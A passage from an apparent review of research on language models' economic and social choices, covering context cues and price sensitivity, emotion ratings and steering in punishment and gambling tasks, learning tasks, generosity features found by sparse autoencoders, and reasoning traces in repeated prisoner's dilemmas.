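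Measuring the effect in money would avoid the problem of scale. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) did this for sales claims such as "Only a few left in stock." They attached a claim to one of two matched products and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the claims and framings they tested won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, so they looked equally strong, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

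Scaling all the weights by the same factor doesn't change this break-even price. Researchers could measure it for small and large quality gaps, after pleasure cues and after practical ones. If quality counts for more relative to price after a pleasure cue, the break-even price should rise faster with the quality gap than it does after a practical cue. A fixed bonus would raise the price by the same amount for every gap.

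### Do models sort problems into categories?

The first step of the theory did better. Sun and colleagues tested it in three ways on seven Gemma and Qwen models.

The first test imitated past experience by having the models read eight shopping problems, with cues but no answers, before a question with no cue. The models chose the premium product 49% of the time when none of the eight problems was about pleasure and 74% of the time when all eight were. In the theory, more experience of consuming has the same effect, because it lowers the threshold for seeing the next choice as one about pleasure.

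The second test used differences between the products. A cue shouldn't matter much if a product is already clearly practical or pleasurable. GPT 5.4 rated measuring tape and dish soap as the most practical products, and watercolour paints and greeting cards as the most pleasurable. The cues had their largest effects on products between these extremes.

Finally, the cues changed the logit gap less when the model had been more certain of its choice without them. A fixed bonus would have changed the gap by the same amount each time.

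Another explanation for much of this is that the models were inferring what the shopper wanted. In Bordalo and colleagues' theory, the shopper knows her own tastes and learns nothing new about them from the setting, but a model advising a stranger lacks this information. If she says that she is treating herself, or that she doesn't want to overpay, a good adviser should take that into account. Eight earlier shopping problems about treats are also evidence of what she wants. Sun and colleagues mention this possibility themselves.

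An earlier shopping experiment suggests how strong such hints can be. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, six models received a sentence about the user's priorities, such as "The user is on a tight budget." The stated priority then dominated the models' choices, and the other features lost most of their influence. To test categorisation separately, researchers could describe the shopper's tastes and budget fully and then change only the setting.

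The effects of model size and reasoning also fit this explanation, since a more capable adviser might well pay more attention to what a customer says. Bordalo and colleagues attribute human sensitivity to context partly to limited attention. If models had a similar limitation, larger models and models with time to reason should be less sensitive. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was about three times as sensitive as the 4-billion one, and GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive than the largest Qwen 3 model. Turning on reasoning mode in the four Qwen 3 models didn't reduce the effect of context, and increased it in two of them.

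With reasoning on, the focus cue shifted both sensitivities as the theory predicted in all four Qwen models, but not with reasoning off. Results for the other cues remained inconsistent. The focus cue is close to an instruction about what to consider, so reasoning may only have helped the models follow it.

### What a mismatch can show

Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people decide by different mechanisms. A mismatch in choices can count against a shared mechanism, although matching choices wouldn't have established one. Guest and Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that if a model works as people do, it should behave as people do, so a model that behaves differently must work differently.

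Guest and Martin argue that researchers who compare neural networks with brains often treat a match as evidence of a shared mechanism, but a mismatch as a flaw to fix with better training. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for people to see, yet researchers seldom conclude that the classifier processes images differently from people.

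By this logic, the fact that all 12 models chose more premium products after pleasure cues is weak evidence about how they chose. Their sensitivities to price and quality could be more informative, but only if both would also have shifted in people in the same experiment. That prediction also assumes that the regression measures attention and that the cues mean the same thing to a model as to a person. If the prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not necessarily the assumption of a shared mechanism.

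The comparison with human attention is weak because researchers can track a person's eyes, but Sun and colleagues inferred models' attention from their choices. By "more attention" they mean only that a model acts as if a feature matters more. Price can also affect a choice by suggesting other things about a product. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) varied the prices of 40 grocery products in prompts to GPT-4o mini. When the price was higher, its responses also implied that competing products cost more and that the customer had paid more last time. Among nearly 1,000 Americans, willingness to buy fell steadily as prices rose, but in the model's responses it rose at first and then fell.

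Sun and colleagues showed both prices in every prompt, so the model didn't have to infer the alternative's price. It could still have treated a high price as a sign of quality, a possibility that Buecheler and colleagues acknowledge for their own experiment. If pleasure cues encouraged that inference, a model would look less sensitive to price even if it used the price information just as much.

The theory could also be wrong about people. Bordalo and colleagues assume the categories instead of deriving them, and other researchers explain similar behaviour by guilt. The justification cue comes from *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods* (2005), in which Okada found that people would pay more money for practical goods but spend more time to get pleasurable ones. Okada argues that pleasure is harder to justify, and that spending time is easier to excuse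 than spending money. This suggests that pleasure can make people more careful with money, but it doesn't refute the theory, because how much people will pay is different from how they respond to a price change.

Guilt can also make buyers less careful. *Does pleasure affect perceptions of price?*, a summary by the business school CEIBS of its own research, reports that splitting a price into a base price and a surcharge increased purchases of pleasurable goods but not practical ones. It suggests that buyers who feel guilty avoid thinking hard about the surcharge. They would then attend less to price, as the categorisation theory predicts, but for a different reason. So even a person whose sensitivities to price and quality both shifted exactly as the theory predicts might not be sorting problems into categories.

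The largest gap in the evidence is that no matched human sample answered the same questions. Sun and colleagues took their predictions from the theory and from earlier studies. One sentence about a gift card might not shift people's sensitivity to both price and quality either.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* comes closest to a fair comparison, since 30 people and 17 models chose between the same pairs of products. A higher customer rating made people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and made 15 of the models 21 to 81 points more likely to do so. A lower price made people 9 points more likely to choose a product, and 13 of the models 15 to 34 points more likely. When the ratings were equal, some models chose almost entirely by price. The effect of a lower price on Llama 4 Maverick's choices rose from 30 points to 93, as if it chose the higher-rated product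 and used price to break ties.

This is better evidence that models and people weigh price and quality differently, although the small human averages could partly reflect people with opposite tastes cancelling out. But the experiment didn't include pleasure and practical cues, so it didn't test whether context changes the weights. To test that, people would have to answer Sun and colleagues' price and quality sweeps after reading the same cues as the models. If people's sensitivities to both price and quality shifted and the models' still didn't, the case for different mechanisms would be much stronger.

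## Emotion and learning from results

Most of the formulas so far describe a calm chooser who already knows the odds. But people often choose while angry or afraid, and often have to learn which options are good by trying them.

### Paying to punish unfairness

People sometimes give up money to punish someone who treated a stranger unfairly, and anger seems to be part of the reason. *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models behave the same way. In its game, two players earn 30 points together, and the first divides them, giving the second between 10 and 15. An observer with 10 points of her own can pay a set cost of 0 to 9 points to wipe out the first player's earnings, but the second player gains nothing from this.

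Each observer faced all 60 combinations of split and cost, and rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were on scales from −100 to 100, first after seeing the split and again after choosing. The main experiment had 1,017 people. The researchers turned each person's age, gender and scores on psychological questionnaires into a persona and gave every persona to four models, which made 4,068 agents. Another 142 people took part in a follow-up.

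The split and the cost vary independently, so researchers can easily measure how each affects punishment. The effect of feelings is harder to measure because researchers can't set them. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier for each group to predict punishment from the split, the cost and the first pair of ratings. They then used a method called SHAP to calculate how much each input contributed to each prediction.

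| | How often they punished | Credit to the split | Credit to the cost | Credit to feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 68% | 9% | 27% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 16% | 21% | 63% |

Five-sixths of the splits were unequal, so an observer who punished every unequal split would punish 83% of the time. DeepSeek-V3's rate was very close to this. GPT-3.5 must have punished some equal splits too, and it punished more often when punishing cost more. People punished more as the split became less equal and less as the cost rose. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, punished less than the other two. Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* also found that reasoning models enforced norms less.

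Wu and colleagues conclude that models put emotion ahead of cost, and that reasoning models are closer to people. The second conclusion depends on the measure. The reasoning models' punishment rates were closest to the human rate, but the study attributed to emotion nearly twice as large a role in their choices as in people's.

The first conclusion is doubtful because the split and the feelings carry much of the same information. Suppose a model punishes every unequal split, and rates its feelings as −50 for unequal splits and +50 for equal ones. The rating would predict every choice, so the classifier could rely mostly on it even if it had no influence on the choices. The models had also seen the cost before they gave their first ratings, while people had not.

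The personas also affected the results. They included a score for emotional reactivity and told the model to forget that it was an AI. Without them, the credit given to feelings in o3-mini's choices fell from 65% to 41%, slightly below the credit given to cost, which rose to 44%. In DeepSeek-R1, feelings still counted for more than cost.

### What a reported feeling can show

The follow-up tested more directly whether reported feelings affect choices. People punished more when they had to rate their feelings, while doing sums in the same format made no difference. Asking for ratings also made the models punish more. The effect was about as large in o3-mini as in people, and larger in the other three models. Wu and colleagues call this the first causal evidence that emotion guides models' moral decisions.

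The result does suggest that writing down a rating can change the choice, much as written reasoning can. But the models wrote their ratings and their choice on a single line, following an example in the prompt that showed an unpleasant feeling, a decision to punish, and then a pleasant feeling. The prompt without ratings also used punishing as its example, so an example of punishment alone can't explain the difference. The models could still have picked up the link between bad feelings and punishment from the example with ratings.

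After the choice, DeepSeek-R1 reported lower pleasantness when it had punished (17) than when it had accepted the split (29), while people ended at about 17 either way. Its rating rose more when it punished, by an average of 69 points compared with 15, but it had started much lower. Wu and colleagues compare this rise to the "warm glow" that people get from helping others.

A rating shows which feeling a model attaches to a situation when asked. It can't show that the model feels anything, or that a similar state would affect its choices if nobody asked. Evidence for such states has to come from inside the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that altering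 such representations changed the behaviour of much smaller models, but it distinguishes the representations from biological emotion. Wu and colleagues didn't examine their models' internal representations, so we don't know whether the ratings reflected anything similar.

### Fear by prompt and fear by steering

Tak and colleagues induced emotions directly, in two ways. One was a prompt that told the model to pretend to feel an emotion and gave examples of how that might sound. The other was to add a steering vector for the emotion to the model's internal activity, using a prompt that didn't mention emotion. They built the vectors from a dataset of texts labelled by emotion. The table compares the effects on Qwen3-4B, with reasoning turned on, to findings from earlier experiments on people.

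| Choice | Emotion | People | Model, by prompt | Model, by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum or gamble | Fear | Gamble less | Almost never gambles | Gambles less, but still responds to the gamble's value |
| Sure sum or gamble | Anger | Gamble more | Gambles more, even when the gamble is worth less | Gambles somewhat more |
| Coin flip with a gain and a loss | Fear | Give losses more weight | Rejects every bet | Demands extra gain before risking any loss |
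| Known or unknown odds | Sadness | Avoid unknown odds less | Avoids them slightly more | Avoids them less, especially at high stakes |

Without an induced emotion, the model chose almost entirely by expected value. Prompted fear exaggerates the human effect, because a frightened person still takes some good bets. Milder wording didn't reliably reduce the exaggeration, but the model's attitude to risk changed smoothly with the strength of steering.

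Steered fear also differs from human fear in how it affects losses. In Tak and colleagues' equation for coin flips, the smallest gain *G* that makes a model willing to risk a loss *L* is

G = F + λL

λ is loss aversion, and *F* is a fixed amount added to the gain required for any bet. Earlier research found that fear raised λ in people, so the extra gain they demanded grew with the possible loss. Steering the model mainly raised *F*. With a λ of 1 and an *F* of $2, for example, the model would accept a possible loss of $5 for a possible gain of $7, and a possible loss of $10 for a possible gain of $12. Under prompted fear, the model never accepted a bet, so λ and *F* could not be estimated.

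The written reasoning also differed between prompting and steering. A larger Qwen model was asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. With the fear prompt, it wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be afraid, then worked out what a frightened person would do. With the steering vector, it wrote that it was shaking, and it repeatedly lost track of whether it should pick the better or the worse option. It chose the $100 both times. Tak and colleagues call the prompted reasoning "thinking about emotion" and the steered reasoning "emotional thinking".

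The researchers consider steering the more human-like method, although its effects were smaller and less reliable. The graded shifts support this view, but the confused reasoning suggests that a strong vector may work partly by disrupting the model in general. Stronger steering also made choices slightly less consistent with the axioms of rational choice. Steering with a random vector of the same strength would help separate the effects of fear from those of disruption.

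Neither method reproduced every human effect. Sadness and disgust made the model reject unfair ultimatum offers more often, as they do in people. Steering the model towards anger made it more generous to welfare recipients, whereas angry people are less generous. With reasoning turned off, steering often changed the tone of the answers without changing the decisions.

### How a win or a loss would feel

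People may choose partly by imagining how each outcome would feel. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted the strength of the ratings with

strength = β × (amount)^ρ

and allowed β and ρ to differ between gains and losses.

When each amount had its own prompt, ρ was at most 0.37 in all nine chat models. Doubling the amount makes the feeling only 15% stronger at a ρ of 0.2, compared with 84% stronger at 0.88, a standard estimate from people's choices. So the models' ratings flatten out as amounts grow, as human value does, but much more sharply.

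Eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 or more at the top of the scale, but losses of that size only about halfway to the bottom. People in the same task rate gains and losses about equally. A Llama model with no training as an assistant showed the same pattern, so training to sound cheerful to users is unlikely to be the whole cause.

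Both patterns largely disappeared when models could compare amounts. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the amounts in a single prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. GPT-5 nano no longer weighted gains more heavily than losses, and Kimi weighted losses slightly more heavily. These models' ratings of £10 therefore depend on whether they rate £5 at the same time. Comparison also affects people's judgements, but Marks and Vollberg note that in people it tends to bring out loss aversion.

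The models' choices showed little of the tilt towards gains found in their ratings. Loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, and a formula based on a model's own ratings didn't reliably predict its choices better than one based on money. Feelings and choices may still come from the same valuation, because a choice always involves a comparison, and comparison also weakened the tilt in the ratings.

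In choices between a gamble and a sure amount, five of the models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. When the two options were worth the same, most models usually took the sure one. This fits the earlier suggestion that models' other preferences show mainly when the options have equal expected value.

### Learning which choices pay

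In all these experiments, the chooser knew the possible outcomes in advance. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included tasks in which players had to learn from results. It compared five models with 360 people, 120 for each of three standard tasks. The models' trained parameters stayed fixed, so the models could improve only by using the record of earlier choices and results in each prompt.

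In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws 80 cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but have penalties that make them worse in the long run. All five models chose the other two decks more often than people did. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from these two better decks, which had the same long-run value. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the one with rarer, larger penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties.

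Li and colleagues fitted a learning rule in which a deck's value fades by a factor *A* each round, and a new result is added if the player draws from it:

new value = A × old value + value of the latest result

If *A* is 0.9, a result from ten rounds ago still counts for 35% as much as a new one. If *A* is 0.5, it counts for 0.1% as much. All five models had a higher *A* than people. *A* works more like memory than like a learning rate, which is what the researchers call it. Here the models had a written record of past results while people had to remember them, which could account for much of the difference.

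All the models except GPT-4o also had higher loss aversion (λ) than people, whereas the values in the gambling experiments were near 1. These results may not conflict, because λ in this task measures how strongly a penalty discourages a player from choosing a deck. A high value could therefore reflect fast learning as much as a dislike of losses.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task tests how players adapt to change. Players match cards by colour, shape or number, without being told which, and the rule changes after eight correct matches in a row. DeepSeek-R1 scored as well as people, and four other models scored higher. Those four mostly made errors by sticking to an old rule, while people made more random errors. The models' errors don't necessarily show rigidity. Even a perfect player usually makes such an error when the rule changes without warning, and better players reach more rule changes.

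### Optimal for what?

In the third task, the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player knows the odds. A coin is hidden under one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and she bets 5% to 95% of her current score on the colour of the box hiding it. The table compares the models with people.

| Model | Total score | Usual bet | Risk aversion | Probability distortion | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
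| o4-mini | Higher | About 90% | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Higher | About 90% | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Higher | Above 60% | Lower | Higher | Closer to people's |
| GPT-4o | Similar | Below 50% | Higher | Higher | Closer to people's |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower | Below 30% | Higher | Higher | Closer to people's |

The models almost always chose the more common colour, while people sometimes chose the other one, especially when the boxes were split six to four. "Distortion" here means treating likely events as even likelier and unlikely ones as even less likely, whereas people usually overweight small chances. The distortion may partly be another description of the models' colour choices, since a player who always chooses the more common colour acts as if a 60% chance were close to certain.

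People bet about 25% of their score when the odds were six to four, and bet more as the odds improved. The models adjusted their bets much less. Li and colleagues defined optimal play as always betting 95% of the score on the likelier colour, which gives the highest average score. At six to four, each such bet multiplies the score by 1.19 on average. But a win multiplies it by 1.95 and a loss by 0.05, so one win and one loss leave the player with about a tenth of the original score.

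A player who wants steady growth over many rounds should instead bet a share of 2p − 1, where *p* is the chance of winning, which is 20% at six to four and 80% at nine to one. People's bets were closer to this pattern than those of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two highest-scoring models. The models' bets were therefore near-optimal only for a player who cares solely about the average score. People's caution may have been sensible for a different goal.

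### Gathering evidence and using it

In the Iowa task, each card both earns points and provides information, so a good score doesn't show which of the two a player handles well. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates them with a task in which one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons covered in each round, and then names the biased one, which is the only answer that counts.

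Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If button A shows red once, its chance becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%

If it shows green, its chance falls to about 6%. The best strategy is to keep updating this way, always press the most likely available button, and name the most likely one at the end. This strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games.

To locate a player's mistakes, the researchers calculated how often a perfect guesser would succeed with the evidence the player had gathered. If the guesser would succeed in 64% of games and the player succeeds in 60%, the player has lost 4 percentage points through poor inference and 3.8 through poor sampling.

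The 50 people in the study succeeded in about 61% of games, roughly as often as the best models. They lost 1.5 points through sampling and 5.8 through inference, whereas eight reasoning models at high effort lost more through sampling than through inference (5.1 and 2.9 points on average). These models lost 10.9 fewer points through inference at high effort than at low effort, but only 3.0 fewer through sampling. A lack of reasoning doesn't seem to explain the weak sampling, since one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, wrote more before choosing which button to press than before giving its final answer.

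Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of how each player remembered evidence and turned it into choices. With more reasoning, the language models weighted early and late evidence more evenly, chose more decisively at the end, and repeated their last choice less. These changes brought them closer to people. But people were fairly close to the best strategy, so a language model that simply got better at the task would also become more like them. The remaining mistakes are better evidence about how the choices are made, and the language models' mistakes still differed from people's.

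Training on human choices didn't remove the difference either. Centaur, a family of language models fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, scored near chance and remained far from people on the fitted measures.

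## Internal features and written reasoning behind a choice

Researchers use all the formulas so far to infer a process from the choices it produces. With an open-weight model, they can also study the process directly by recording every number the model computes while producing an answer, changing a few of them, and running the same choice again with everything else identical. Nobody can do this with a person, because brain scans combine the activity of vast numbers of cells, and someone who faces the same choice twice may remember the first time.

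A model's written reasoning would be easier to study than millions of numbers, but only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, which it passes to the next layer. Llama 3.1 (8B), for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts.

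A sparse autoencoder is a second network that untangles these lists. Researchers train it to rewrite a list *h* as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction *d* is a "feature", and *f* measures how active it is. For any one token, the autoencoder sets nearly every *f* to zero, so a few features have to account for the whole list. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as sadness or equal division.

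Activation patching tests whether a feature affects the answer. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, records how active the feature is, and substitutes that value while the model processes a second prompt. If the second answer moves towards the first, the feature has an effect. Patching needs a pair of matched prompts each time, whereas researchers can reuse a steering vector, like the ones Cook and colleagues added in the dictator game, with any prompt.

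### Features for generosity and selfishness

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, by Shuhuai Zhang and colleagues, applied all of these methods to Llama 3.1 (8B). The model had to divide $100 with another player by writing the amount to give as a single whole number. The prompt called it "a generous decision maker", "a selfish decision maker" or just "a decision maker". On average, it gave 49.1% when called generous, 22.1% when called selfish and 46.4% with no adjective. Nearly all of the difference between the generous and selfish prompts therefore came from the word "selfish".

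Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between the model's internal activity at the end of the generous prompt and at the end of the selfish one. They scored each feature by how much of this difference lay along its direction. They repeated this with eight variations of the prompt pair, which changed the sum of money, the wording or the adjectives, and kept only the features that scored highly and pointed the same way in all nine pairs. They selected the top 2,048 of about 8.4 million features. Most of these were in the middle layers, peaking around layer 20.

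The researchers gave the model 180 questions from six standard tests to see what else these features respond to. Half of the questions call for quick associations, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and half need several steps, as in arithmetic word problems. The researchers labelled 327 features "System 1" for being relatively more active on the quick questions, and 328 "System 2" for being relatively more active on the multistep ones. The names come from a popular theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. System 1 features were more common in layers 13 to 20, and System 2 features in layers 21 to 26.

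The multistep features affected giving much more than the quick-association features did. When the researchers ran the generous prompt but gave the multistep features their values from the selfish one, average giving fell by 10.3 percentage points, nearly two fifths of the 27-point difference between the prompts. The same swap lowered giving by 1.0 point for the quick-association features and by 0.6 points for a random set of unclassified features. Patching in the other direction raised giving under the selfish prompt in a similar pattern.

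The multistep features may matter because arithmetic problems and the dictator game both involve many numbers, rather than because the model has to deliberate in order to share. The model answered with one number and wrote no reasoning. One multistep feature in layer 23 makes the tokens "split" and "50" more likely, and another in layer 28 does the same for "zero" and "0". Changing such features is bound to affect a numerical answer.

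Zhang and colleagues also sorted features by the words they promote. Patching the features that promote strategic words, such as "keep" and "equal", changed giving substantially, while patching those that promote emotional words had little effect. About nine in ten of the emotional features promoted negative words, which the researchers suggest might reflect guilt avoidance. Guilt seems unlikely to explain the giving, since these features affected it so little. The sorting was crude, since the keywords for self-interest included "small" and "cannot".

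### The same vector in other games

The researchers then combined the 655 labelled features into a steering vector and added it while the model answered the prompt without an adjective. Steering towards generosity moved the model's gifts towards an equal split, and steering towards selfishness moved them towards zero.

The vector also changed the model's choices in games that the researchers hadn't used to build it. As the sender in a trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered toward generosity and 2.8% when steered equally strongly toward selfishness. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game shifted in the same directions.

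The results for responders in the ultimatum game are harder to explain by generosity, because the generous push raised the smallest offer that the model would accept. A stronger dislike of inequality could have this effect, but a stronger wish to benefit the other player should lower that minimum. In *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood* (2026), children who shared more in the dictator game also tended to be more willing to accept low offers.

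Alternatively, the vector may push answers towards larger amounts. Each of these games required a whole number, and pushing towards generosity raised it every time. Zhang and colleagues checked this by applying the vector to three puzzles, including one about a bat and a ball that cost $12 together, where the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The vector barely changed the answers.

This rules out an effect on all numbers alike. But a mild push towards larger amounts could still show up only in the games, because many answers to a question about sharing are plausible, while a puzzle has one correct answer and perhaps one tempting wrong one. A stricter test would be to ask the model how much it would keep, since that number should fall if the vector represents generosity.

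The evidence comes from one fairly small model. The researchers found the features by telling it to be generous or selfish, so the features might represent how the model plays a character. As with Cook and colleagues' vectors, the unsteered model may also reach its usual 46% without using them. Switching the features off under the neutral prompt would help settle this.

### Is human generosity intuitive?

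Zhang and colleagues say their "System 1" and "System 2" labels don't imply that the model has two human-like ways of thinking. But they note that the link between fairness and the multistep features is consistent with theories in which people need self-control to override a selfish impulse.

The evidence for such theories is mixed. Researchers usually test them by rushing people or giving them something to memorise while they decide how much to share. Across dozens of these experiments, the average effect on giving is close to zero, though results vary between studies. In *Age-dependent changes in intuitive and deliberative cooperation* (2023), time pressure increased giving in the dictator game in every age group except working-age adults, where it made no difference.

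The seven studies in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* had each person answer twice, first under time pressure with their memory occupied, and then with unlimited time to reconsider. The paper concludes that the first response, whether selfish or generous, usually determines the final choice. Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, reviewed a wider range of social decisions and found that intuition favours self-protection. Intuitively, people avoid being harmed or harming others, and dislike having less than others. These findings don't provide a clear human pattern for Llama's features to match.

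Another problem with the comparison is that a rushed person thinks less, while Llama passes every token through the same 32 layers however hard the question is. The text a model writes before it answers is a closer counterpart to human deliberation.

### Words in the explanation

Compassionate or empathetic people tend to use certain kinds of words. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, looked for those words in language models' explanations of their choices in dictator games. The models played as randomly generated people, were paired with a stranger or a friend, and could sometimes take money as well as give it. Ma counted words in 18 categories, including positive emotion, sadness and "I" or "me", and tested whether each category predicted larger gifts.

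Every model, including GPT-4o and the largest Llama, had both positive and negative relationships, whereas all of them would have been positive if the explanations had followed the human pattern. The most consistent categories were positive emotion, which matched the expected pattern in eight of ten models, and words about belonging, such as "our" and "friends", which matched it in nine. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was no more human-like in its choices.

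Ma concludes that the models' reasoning lacks consistent textual markers of human decision-making. The results support this for the categories Ma chose, but Ma took the expected pattern from research on compassionate and empathetic language, not from people's explanations of what they gave in the same games. Some categories are also very broad and include words such as "is" and "just". People's explanations might not have shown the expected pattern either.

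Ma also warns that the explanations may be rationalisations. The same suspicion arose when models justified dictator-game offers with ultimatum-game reasoning. To test for this, researchers have to compare the text with what the model would do at each point in it. Word counts can't detect it because they compare one text with another.

### Following a decision sentence by sentence

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model played 50 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each of five scripted opponents and was not told which one it faced. One opponent, tit-for-tat, copies the model's previous move. Another, the grim opponent, cooperates until the model defects once, then defects forever. Of the other three, one always cooperates, one always defects, and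 one chooses at random.

The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about the type of opponent and one about whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability of each answer, then restored the text and moved on to the next sentence. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those after the full reasoning.

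| Opponent | Correctly identified, before → after | Probability of the best move, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

The model typically settled on its move 98% of the way through its written reasoning, so the text was not just a justification for a decision it had already made. Its answer about the opponent settled earlier, typically 29% of the way through against the constant defector and 88% against tit-for-tat. Changes in this answer also predicted later changes in the choice of move better than the reverse.

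Tirapongprasert and colleagues say that reasoning generally helps the model find the best move, but their table is also consistent with reasoning simply making the model more likely to defect, whoever it faces. Before reasoning, the model had roughly a 30% chance of defecting against each of the four opponents. Afterwards, the chance was 83 to 94% against the first three, where defecting is always best, and 65% against tit-for-tat, where cooperating is best. Against the random opponent, the model chose well even though it usually didn't recognise whom it faced.

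The reasoning about tit-for-tat often started well and then went wrong. In 95% of the rounds where the model settled on the wrong strategy for its opponent, it had identified the right one earlier in the text. In one round, it was almost certain that its opponent was playing tit-for-tat from about the 50th sentence to the 67th, where it reconsidered one of its own earlier defections. By the 75th sentence, that belief had disappeared and the probability of defecting was rising. Some of these errors are excusable, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after a run of mutual defections tit-for-tat looks just like a player that always defects.

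As with the emotion ratings in the punishment game, asking the model for a belief may produce one that it wouldn't otherwise have used. The researchers therefore also removed individual sentences from its reasoning and measured how its predictions for later sentences changed. Sentences that summed up the opponent's behaviour had strong effects on later sentences about the opponent. This shows that the model used what it had written, although the researchers didn't let it rewrite the rest and reach a new decision.

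The written reasoning also leaves out some words that the model seems to be preparing to say. The researchers used a method that estimates these words from the model's middle layers. In one round, they found words about exploitation 605 tokens before the model wrote any. In 74% of rounds, such words were among the top 20 candidates at some point but never appeared in the text. For words about punishment, the figure was 71%. With 20 candidates for every token of a long text, some of these matches must be chance. But words about exploitation were least common against the constant defector, whom nobody can exploit, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. It is unknown whether these words influenced the choice, because the researchers didn't remove them from the model's activity the way Zhang and colleagues removed their features.

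### Do people know why they chose?

A mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its choices would be poor by human standards only if people explained their own choices well. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and that most of their explanations are guesses made afterwards. Many psychologists have accepted this view.

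Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can report fairly accurately how they weighed the attributes of their options, at least for simple purchases. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

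People drew on more than their own choices to judge their preferences. Other participants, who saw the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, scored 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. But individuals ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They assigned random preference weights to 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and trained the models on examples of each character's choices, without including the weights in the training data. The models then had to report the weights without seeing any of their own earlier choices. Their reports correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they were using. Before training, the models' reports correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with those same weights, so common-sense guesses about the characters can't explain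 the result.

Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. For characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't specified, the correlations rose from 0.46 and 0.40 to 0.71 and 0.70. Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with the best human result, about 0.80, but the participants in that study had no such training. The human figure is also an average of separate correlations for each person, while the models' figures pool all the characters. Learning a preference could also have taught the models to describe it, so they may not have examined their own workings.

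Morris and colleagues tested whether people knew not only which attributes had mattered to them but also how they had decided. They asked people whether they had weighed all the attributes together or used a shortcut, such as looking at only the most important one. Between 35 and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from random guessing. Plunkett and colleagues asked the models only how much weight they gave each attribute, and estimated the true weights by assuming that the models added up all five attributes. Only 40% of the people in Morris and colleagues' studies decided that way.

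## Where the preferences come from and how training changes them

Researchers can train copies of a language model on different data and compare their choices. This is close to raising the same child twice to see whether she would still split money equally, which nobody can do. Such training experiments are expensive, so many explanations of models' preferences still depend on tests of finished models.

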